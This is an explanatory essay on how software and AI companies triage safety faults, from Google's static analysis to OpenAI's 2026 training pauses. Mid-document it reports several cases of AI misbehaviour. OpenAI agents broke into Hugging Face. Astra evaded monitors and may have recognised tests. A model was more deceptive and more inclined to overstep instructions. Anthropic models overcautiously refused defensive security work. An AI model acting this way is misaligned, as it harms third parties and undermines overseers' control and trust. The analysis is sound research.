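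In May 2009, Google held a companywide "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. So a low fix rate can reflect sensible triage, and doesn't by itself show that engineers are neglecting serious problems.

Google had more success with its compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. A compiler can issue a warning, which lets the programmer carry on, or an error, which stops the build. Google's developers ignored the warnings, so the compiler teams turned selected ones into errors. Before switching on a new error, the team searched the entire codebase for existing cases and wrote fixes for the code's owners to approve. Without this cleanup, the error would have blocked people over faults they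 had not caused.

These errors work much like launch-blocking evaluations, and the warnings like tracking evaluations. At Google, an error must be easy for programmers to understand and fix, and it must never stop correct code. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that many serious problems can't meet these conditions, so Google shows them during code review instead.

Google also surveyed developers about the same kinds of error caught at different times. The developers said 74% of the problems caught by the compiler were real, compared with only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Tests and reviewers had already removed most of the harmful cases from that code. This supports the suspicion that Infer's nightly list contained less important bugs. But timing probably mattered too, because Sadowski and colleagues found that programmers hesitate to change code that has already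 been tested and released.

In Google's review tool, a reviewer can click "Please fix" on a warning, and anyone involved can click "Not useful". In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day. If "Not useful" clicks for one type of check exceed 10% of "Please fix" clicks, Google turns the check off until its author improves it.

Programmers may click "Not useful" on a warning that is correct. About once a week, a programmer complained that one check had wrongly flagged a formatting mistake. The check was right every time, but its message was unclear. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to say exactly what the code would accept. Google counts a correct warning that nobody acts on as an "effective false positive", which gives its tool developers a reason to care about whether bugs get fixed as well as found.

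The 10% rule suits bugs of ordinary severity. A check for a rare but disastrous fault can be worth an engineer's time even if most of its warnings are wrong. This is why Facebook accepts more false alarms about security and privacy than about crashes.

### Storing passwords when nobody mentions security

Infer and FindBugs told programmers about specific faults, but a series of experiments led by Alena Naiakshina tested whether programmers would think of a safety measure themselves. The programmers had to finish a website's registration page, which includes storing users' passwords. A careful programmer stores only a hash, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse, and mixes in a random string called a salt so that identical passwords produce different hashes. The page works equally well without either, so a demonstration would not reveal that they were missing.

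Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, gave 40 computer science students in Bonn eight hours for a programming task that involved storing passwords. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and the other half that the study was about how easy programming tools are to use. Of the 20 students told to store the passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Of the other 20, two tried and none succeeded.

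Eight of the students who were not given the instruction did not know that hashing and salting were important. Three said getting the page to work mattered more, and two said security was not part of the task. So a lack of knowledge explains only some of the failures. Some students also said they would have behaved differently at a real company.

To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up for *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) and hired 43 freelance developers for €100 or €200 each. They excluded one from the analysis because he guessed that it was a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers given the security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 without it. This was a generous standard because it accepted outdated methods that an attacker could break.

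When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the supposed client asked for secure storage. All 18 freelancers who got this request changed their code, taking a median of just over three hours. One asked for another €20. Another called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, using an outdated hash with no salt. Twelve of the 18 used some kind of hash and three used reversible encryption. The other three used Base64, which one of them called "very tough to decrypt", although it is an encoding that anyone can reverse.

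The freelancers seem to have treated security as extra work that deserved extra pay. At a fee of €100, 11 of 31 accepted the job when the description asked for secure storage, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't mention security. Among those who took the job, higher pay had no statistically significant effect on security, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, added 36 professionals employed by various firms. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, but the instruction still made a significant difference to them. They knew they were taking part in research, which might have made them more careful. However, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, report that telling freelancers about the research in a repeat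 of the earlier study made no significant difference. When the researchers asked 44 other freelancers to review insecure password code instead of writing their own, mentioning security had a similar effect.

The choice of tools may also matter. Half the students worked with Spring, a framework that includes secure password storage, and everyone who tried to use that feature scored 6 out of 7 for security. Students who had to build the protection themselves scored between 2 and 6. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but company developers also made better choices with Spring. Spring didn't help students who never thought of security, because they had to turn the protection on.

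### The same task with AI assistants

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with programmers who could use AI assistants. For their larger study, in the first half of 2024, they hired 80 freelancers. They asked a quarter to store passwords securely, a quarter to use an AI tool, and a quarter to do both. The rest got neither instruction, but everyone was free to use AI.

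| Participants | Hashed at first submission without a security instruction | Hashed at first submission with one |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, 2019 study | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers in 2024, no instruction to use AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Freelancers in 2024, told to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The assistants made little difference unless somebody had asked for security. Across all four groups, 46 people reported using an assistant. At first, 3 of the 22 users without a security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 22 of the 24 users who had one.

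Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI improved security among people who received both the security instruction and the instruction to use AI. Their evidence is that all 13 people who used an assistant hashed the passwords, compared with only one of the seven who didn't use one. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, so they may have paid less attention to the security instruction too. Among people who received only the security instruction, 9 of 11 AI users and 7 of 9 others hashed the passwords. That comparison is also imperfect because people chose whether to use AI, but it suggests that the benefit was small.

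In a smaller 2023 study of 21 students, some received good security advice from ChatGPT but didn't follow it. One asked about checking passwords, adopted every suggestion except a secure hashing method, and later said they had not been aware of security. Two others had trouble installing the secure library ChatGPT recommended, so they asked for something that needed no installation and pasted in the weaker code it gave them.

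Follow-up requests worked well, as they had in 2019. After the first submission, the researchers asked again the 41 freelancers whose passwords were not secure, and 35 sent new versions. The other six thought their passwords were already safe. By the end, people who had received no instruction at the start averaged 5.2 out of 7, slightly more than the 4.6 averaged by people who had received only the security instruction from the beginning.

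This result complicates the lesson of Infer's nightly list, because these programmers also had to return to code they thought they had finished. But here the client made the request, which concerned one fault and went to the person who had recently written the code. The nightly list guaranteed none of these advantages. A late report can therefore still succeed if someone with authority asks a particular person for a particular repair and checks the result.

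The assistants of 2023 and 2024 mostly answered questions and supplied pieces of code. A coding agent of 2026 can write the whole registration page, and may well hash the passwords without a reminder because secure examples are so common, though the experiments can't show whether it would. They do show that the person giving the instructions may leave out security. An agent has fewer examples to draw on when a security requirement is unusual or specific to one company.

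### Deadlines and unfinished work

One freelancer in the 2019 study said he neglected security because he lacked time, although the client had set no deadline. He may have had other jobs waiting. Time pressure can come from the rest of someone's workload as well as from a launch date, and people's complaints about it don't show how much harm it does.

In 2020, Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering. Most of the better studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under pressure. The effect depends on the task. Mäntylä and colleagues published an experiment in 2014 in which 54 people reviewed requirements and wrote test cases. Moderate time pressure made them more efficient with no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. Mäntylä's team concluded that such pressure could be useful for short periods on well-structured, straightforward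 work.

That distinction helps clarify the dispute over OpenAI's shrinking test times. Running a prepared set of evaluations is well-structured work, so a tighter deadline may do it little harm. Testers under pressure will probably first give up the less structured work of looking for faults nobody has thought of, because nobody can say what they would have found. The experiment covered small tasks over short periods, so it doesn't support keeping a safety team under pressure through release after release.

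Programmers sometimes record what they left undone in code comments, such as "TODO" or "temporary hack". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. In 2023, Bhatia, Khomh and Adams compared 318 open-source machine learning projects with 318 other projects and found that the median share of such comments was about twice as high in the machine learning projects. The comments were more common in code that prepares data and builds models than in code that checks and deploys models.

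These comments record only the shortcuts that programmers noticed and were willing to admit. A project with few of them may have little debt, or its programmers may not have written it down. Many open-source machine learning projects are also research code that nobody expected to maintain. Still, a fault introduced during data preparation or model building can affect a model's behavior, and the shortcut that caused it is much harder to find if nobody recorded it.

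### What carries over to model behavior

The effect of an explicit instruction should carry over best, because it depends on what people pay attention to rather than how hard the repair is. An engineer building a medical chatbot is more likely to deal with dangerous advice if the requirements mention it. But 8 of the 21 freelancers who had the instruction in 2019 still delivered insecure code, so someone also has to check the result. In the password experiments, the client could do this just by looking in the database. In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no evaluation to check whether its models followed it.

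Infer's success during code review is harder to reproduce. The nearest equivalent would be to run behavior tests on each change to a model's training data or rewards while the engineer who proposed it is still working on it. That could have caught the reward that spread goblins through ChatGPT's answers. But faults can also come from a combination of changes, as OpenAI suspected with its flattering update. Testing ten changes separately takes 10 runs, but testing every combination would take 1,023. And if a combination fails, it is unclear which engineer should get the warning.

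Behavior tests are also a poor substitute for compiler errors because their results vary by chance. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions, and a launch-blocking test asks 1,000 questions and fails the model if it gives even one dangerous answer. The model will pass about 37% of the time. If engineers can rerun a failed test up to twice, the model will pass about 75% of the time, even if no one has fixed anything. Asking more questions and forbidding engineers to rerun a test until it passes would both help, but neither would make the result as clear as a compiler error.

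The largest difference is the time and work a repair takes. Google's programmers could often accept a ready-made fix with one click, and the freelancers typically needed an afternoon at most. No fix in these studies required another training run or a delayed launch. The 70% fix rate for Infer is therefore very weak evidence of how often a frontier lab would repair an equally well-documented fault in a model.

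When a proper repair takes a lot of effort, people may choose an easier change that looks like one. The students who couldn't install a secure library did this, as did the freelancer who finished in ten minutes. Adding an instruction to a model's system prompt can also be a change of this kind. Six of the 18 freelancers who received the late request in 2019 sent back passwords that were still not secure, and a bug tracker that recorded only whether they had responded would have counted all 18 as fixed.

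## Launches and training runs that were held back

AI companies sometimes give up weeks of work for safety. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training, put its largest planned run on hold, delayed one model and scrapped the release of another. Most of the details come from OpenAI's own announcements, which are fairly precise about dates but name almost nobody who made a decision.

### Two weeks without training

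OpenAI's first pause came right after it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could resume.

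OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It spent the time attacking its own research environments to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring to more runs. It locked away the model behind most of the attack and, according to its summary of the incident, moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The summary doesn't give the number of staff or the projects they left. Still, the responsible AI teams in the interview studies lacked engineers' time more often than anything else.

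The largest planned training run waited longer because OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs to test how the model behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The hold lasted at most six weeks. It may have delayed the run by less than that, because OpenAI didn't give the run's original start date. OpenAI also didn't publish the results that the smaller runs had to achieve.

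OpenAI moved paused safety and alignment research into the secure environments first. A significant amount of other work was still paused on August 18.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did report that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, so a cluster that could run 120 copies of a model without monitoring can run only about 100 with it. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI will need the extra computing power for as long as it keeps monitoring.

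### How a test result becomes a stop rule

Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and was delayed for a different reason. On August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

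"Critical" is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written policy on severe risks. Staff run automated tests and compare the scores with cutoffs they chose in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has reached either danger level and can order a deeper investigation. The panel then reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

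A model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

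This rule applies to what a model could do, so it can work before anyone gets hurt, whereas most triage begins with a complaint or an incident. OpenAI also treated its own uncertainty as a reason to act. With the flattering ChatGPT update and the June security alert, uncertainty had been a reason to continue.

OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also told the US government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Whether this satisfied the rule depends on the word "specified". Read literally, the rule gives OpenAI considerable discretion, because the halt ends as soon as the company has written down an adequate standard. OpenAI announced stricter controls along with the finding. Another passage in the framework requires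 the safeguards to work during development, which fits the decision to pause only the work that lacked them.

### What Astra had to show

By September 1, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. According to the model's system card, OpenAI's experts had set Astra to attack a browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have argued for the lower rating, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

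OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first warning. The advisory group had made its recommendation, and the leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They had several encouraging results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when given very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
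| Serious misbehavior flagged in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

OpenAI had based the break-in test on the Hugging Face incident, and by then it was training its models to avoid the behavior behind that incident. A good result may therefore show only that Astra had learned to avoid that kind of cheating. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to warn that finding no failures in these tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere, partly because models can recognize tests.

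Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model had more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a backup in case the model's training failed. It judged the overall risk acceptable and disclosed the weakness on the day of release.

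Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no number. OpenAI could have used the same words to approve Astra if it had refused 80% of the hacking requests. AI Lab Watch had already criticized this vagueness in the 2025 version. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it judged the document better than the previous one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally gave no required level of assurance.

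The delay had a commercial cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI considers cyberdefense sales a critical source of revenue. The company at first limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

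In late September, OpenAI scrapped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its instructions. OpenAI had promised after the flattering 2025 update to block launches over bad behavior, and this decision is the best public evidence that it sometimes does. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

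### Whether the rule already applied in July

Some critics think OpenAI should have invoked its stop rule before it tested Astra. Nolan (2026) interviewed several of them for Fortune within days of OpenAI admitting its part in the break-in. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model that had attacked Hugging Face looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the policy, but said the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute because the attack might not have used the most severe kind of flaw.

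OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and in September it called Astra the first model it was rating at that level. The critics have a good case, at least under the second definition of Critical, because the agents had combined several unknown flaws and worked for days without human direction. The label would have changed little for the main attacking model, since OpenAI locked it away and later deactivated it. But a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop. Without one, OpenAI could treat the July pause as voluntary and decide how long it lasted.

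OpenAI and its critics had also disagreed in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking. The critics said the rating required protections against the model misbehaving during large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework mentions that condition where it describes the risk, but not where it lists the safeguards, so the critics' reading is closer to the text.

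### How companies rewrite their rules

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18, with Astra's rating already in doubt, it was still planning the revision. It had some reason to revise, because the 2025 version contains no detailed safeguards for a Critical model. But a company that writes the standard when it already has a finished model to release will be tempted to write one the model can meet.

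In an earlier revision, in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list of risks. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now handle persuasion through its usage rules or treat it as a matter for society and regulators. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT. The old framework probably would not have stopped that release either. Because the definition is so strict, the stop rule covers a few catastrophic risks, and everything else goes through ordinary triage.

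The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted by Axios, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

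This is a serious argument, since a pause by the most careful company could hand the lead to a careless one. But every company can make it, most think of themselves as the careful one, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Competition is also the reason a pledge to pause is useful, because a company with no rivals would have much less reason to stop its safety work early. Anthropic's argument relies on a prediction about what competitors would do, while OpenAI's exception requires evidence of what a competitor has done.

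OpenAI's summer slowdown was a small test of that prediction. The company slowed down alone for several weeks and still released its most capable model in early September, though this doesn't show what would happen to a company that paused for a year. Anthropic may still pause despite dropping the pledge, since it later reported delaying one model's initial training for security work.

### Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

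Anthropic had already applied its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3. These were meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. The policy led to more filters and tighter security, which a company can accept much more easily than a halt.

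Critics objected to how Anthropic had set the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that about a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed its security requirements to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model. The change may have been sensible, because insiders are very hard to stop. But Anthropic wrote the requirement, changed it and then judged itself compliant, all within a short time.

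The Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test. According to OpenAI's framework, reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing ability. That position is easier to defend for a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and ban users. Moonshot let anyone download Kimi in November, and people who run a model themselves can leave out the filters. Removing the material gives only partial protection, because users with enough skill could train some of the missing knowledge back in.

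### The case for gradual release

The companies' best defense is that they weigh the harm of releasing a model against the harm of withholding it. An overcautious model can hurt people too. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face ended up using an open Chinese model, Forlini reports. OpenAI's selective pause was proportionate in this sense, because halting everything would also have stopped the safety research it needed before it could resume.

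Releasing a model in stages lets a company learn while any damage is still limited. With Astra, OpenAI planned to watch how a few trusted testers used the hacking features before offering them more widely. A company can also use this approach as an excuse to release models too readily. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. He thought the approach OpenAI now described favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI slowed Astra without requiring that kind of evidence.

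OpenAI twice postponed the launch of an open model it had planned for the summer of 2025. People would download the model and run it themselves, so OpenAI could not have taken it back once it was released. AI News reported that at the second postponement Aidan Clark, who led the work, said OpenAI's bar for such a model was high and the team needed more time. OpenAI cited both safety and quality, so the delay can't be credited to safety alone.

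The timing of these decisions is a fair test of the companies' case:

| Decision | What prompted it | Had harm already occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons | None reported |
| OpenAI postpones its open model, summer 2025 | Safety and quality standards | None reported |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
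| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Tests of its hacking ability | Not by Astra, but weeks after the break-in |
| OpenAI scraps the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | Not by this model, but after the break-in |
| Moonshot removes training data, before October 2026 | Concern about misuse | None reported |

Companies do act before harm occurs, mostly by adding a safeguard or delaying a single product. The broadest stop, which interrupted training on several models, came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is partly true, because the finding about Astra came from tests and would have called for some response anyway. But a spokesperson told reporters that Astra was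 late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring addressed a weakness that some of its staff had seen signs of in May.

Gradual release can't justify that delay, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved, and the company that was harmed had not agreed to take part in the test. A company also can't learn from harm it hasn't noticed. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

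## How reliable accounts of one's own practice are

OpenAI is the main source for how long it paused training in 2026, and its staff are the main source for how little time they had to test models. Both accounts are self-reports, which people or organizations give of their own conduct, rather than records or observations. Most research on responsible AI also relies on self-reports, as the method counts in the review of 161 studies showed. Outsiders can rarely check self-reports from a frontier lab, but researchers have checked those of ordinary programmers and found some large errors.

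### What programmers said and what software recorded

For *Developer Testing in the IDE* (2019), Beller, Gousios and colleagues used plug-ins for four code editors to log the work of 2,443 programmers over two and a half years. The plug-ins recorded when someone read, wrote or ran a test (code that checks whether other code works). Most of the programmers used a plug-in called WatchDog, which also displayed questions about their testing when they registered a project.

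On average, the programmers estimated that testing would take about half of their time, but WatchDog recorded 28%. Some may have repeated the old rule of thumb that testing takes half of development time without thinking about their own week. In an earlier study by the same team, students spent 9% of their time on testing and overestimated it threefold.

Programmers also misdescribed what their projects contained. Among projects that programmers said had tests of a common type, the plug-in found any sign of them in only 43%. That figure may be too low, because some people used the plug-in only briefly and may not have touched their tests in that time. When Beller and colleagues kept only the heaviest users and gave each the same weight, it rose to 73%. Programmers followed test-driven development, in which they write each test before the code it checks, in only 12% of the projects where they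 claimed to use it, and then only to a small degree.

The plug-ins could not record tests that people ran by hand, from a command line or on a separate server, so the real gaps are probably smaller. Beller and colleagues also found that their own earlier analysis had swapped the labels for reading test code and reading ordinary code. They could correct the mistake because they still had the data, whereas an interviewer who suspects that someone has misremembered a launch usually has no record to check.

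### Faster in their own estimation

In a trial for METR, programmers believed AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

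The developers timed themselves, so these times were also self-reported, but they logged each task separately and usually recorded their screens. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but not how much AI changed the time a given task took.

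Safety testimony includes both observations and claims about what would have happened under other conditions. Testers can report from experience that their team had less than a week, but a claim that another month would have uncovered a fault compares the launch with one that never happened. OpenAI's claim that automation has made up for shorter testing relies on a similar comparison, and it deserves the same caution unless the company publishes results from both methods.

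AI tools have improved greatly since that trial, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. Both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Even a randomized trial can mislead when developers choose whether to join and which tasks to submit.

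The developers' forecasts had some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

None of these programmers had much to gain from a wrong answer, so their errors were probably honest. They were also judging familiar work while being timed. Safety engineers seldom learn which injuries a fix prevented, so they have less chance to correct a mistaken belief about what works. But people may remember an argument over a dangerous fault better than an ordinary afternoon of testing. The experiments are a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how long work takes and what effect it has, but a weak reason to doubt their word that a particular meeting took place.

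### When everything is important

Researchers have no equivalent of WatchDog for safety work, so they often compare what people call important with what they say they do. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, which studies developers who build products on models trained by others. They analyzed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI.

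In the survey, 96% of respondents rated checking a model's original training data as very or extremely important. Of the 16 people interviewed, only three described looking at what a dataset contained, and five described reading up on a model before using it. Fourteen described testing the model later, though for some this meant trying a few random examples. One interviewee said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

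The contrast suggests that awareness far exceeds practice, but different people answered the two sets of questions. The survey can't settle the matter, because Gao and colleagues kept it short by asking only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. This left out the early checks that seemed to be missing. In the interviews, they asked about people's concerns before their practices, hoping to tie the answers to real experience. That order may also have encouraged people to come up with a practice for each concern they had just raised.

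The importance ratings are of little use for studying triage. Respondents rated eight concerns, and the averages all fell between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5. They could rate every concern as important without having to choose between them, as engineers must in triage. It would be better to ask respondents which three of eight faults they would fix if they had only enough engineers for three.

Irresponsible or unintended use of the software got the lowest rating, yet it played a part in 30.9% of the incidents. Developers may underrate it, perhaps because they see it as the user's fault. But the incidents mostly involved other people's products, so they can't show whether any participant's account of their own work was false.

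### Which way each error pushes

People's memories of their work can err in either direction, overstating some things and understating others. Beller and colleagues cite research in which people predicted task times quite accurately once they had written records of how their earlier predictions had turned out. Without records, someone describing safety work will probably remember a heated argument about a launch and forget the many faults that nobody discussed. Interviews are therefore likely to overstate open conflict and understate how often issues are neglected without anyone deciding to neglect them.

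The wish to look good, which researchers call social desirability bias, mostly makes practice seem better than it is, because people overstate their testing and leave out their shortcuts. It can also lead a safety specialist to exaggerate how firmly they objected to a decision that later went wrong.

People who fear their employer hide problems, especially current staff who speak under their own names. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Anonymity reduces this fear, but it also makes an account harder to check and exaggeration less risky for the source.

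People who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, plus five people from their own contacts. Two of the 18 interviews were unusable. People who volunteer an hour to talk about AI failures probably care about them more than most, which makes the industry look more aware than it is. If they also have more grievances, their accounts make their managers look more obstructive than they are. When a company chooses who speaks to a reporter, the selection is biased in the company's favor.

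Resignations can distort the picture much more. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees think its launches are rushed. If 10% of them resign in a year, along with 2% of everyone else, 36 people leave, 20 of whom think launches are rushed. If half of those 20 speak out, and only one of the other 16 does, then 10 of the 11 public accounts will describe rushed launches, although only a fifth of the staff held that view. All ten may be right about the launches, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many colleagues agreed, and those who stayed and said nothing didn't necessarily disagree.

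Hindsight makes warnings seem clearer than they were. After a failure, staff may sincerely remember knowing what would happen, and critics more readily see negligence. The company, however, has an incentive to describe the failure as hard to foresee. The two accounts of the HH decision differ in this way, with one presenting the warnings as clearer than the other does. Messages written before a failure, like those in the Meta case, are not distorted by hindsight.

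All of these accounts also cover an unrepresentative set of problems, because a fault that a company leaves unfixed without any harm rarely becomes public. Suppose a company knowingly leaves 1,000 faults unfixed, ten of them hurt someone, and newspapers report four of those. Outsiders see four neglected faults, all of them harmful, although only 1% of the neglected faults caused harm. This makes leaving a fault unfixed look more reckless than it usually is. It also hides the cases in which a team ignored a fault that could have killed people but happened not to.

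Some harmful faults also stay hidden. Gao and colleagues linked only 4 of the 874 incidents to a model's original training data. The database depends largely on what users and journalists notice, and they see the bad answer but not the data that caused it.

### Companies grading themselves

A company's account of itself has most of the same weaknesses, and a legal department may have edited it. It may also vary with the audience, as OpenAI's two reports on the Hugging Face incident did.

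One way to check companies is to compare their promises with what they later publish. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, which set up no way to monitor them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff at the end of 2024.

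Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had disclosed themselves, so a zero could mean either a broken promise or undisclosed work. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and some may have had security reasons for saying nothing. A high score can also mean little, since fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either.

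The indicator closest to triage was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did. OpenAI, despite its high total, was among the 14 companies that had not published enough to show this.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because the company worked with two child-safety organizations. By the end of 2024, Meta staff had already written messages, which a court later made public, about romantic chatbots and rejected parental controls. Wang and colleagues had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them, so the score was correct under their rules. But someone relying on the score alone would not have known about the dispute inside the company.

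The scoring takes judgment. Two researchers first scored everything separately and disagreed on 24% of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were so vague.

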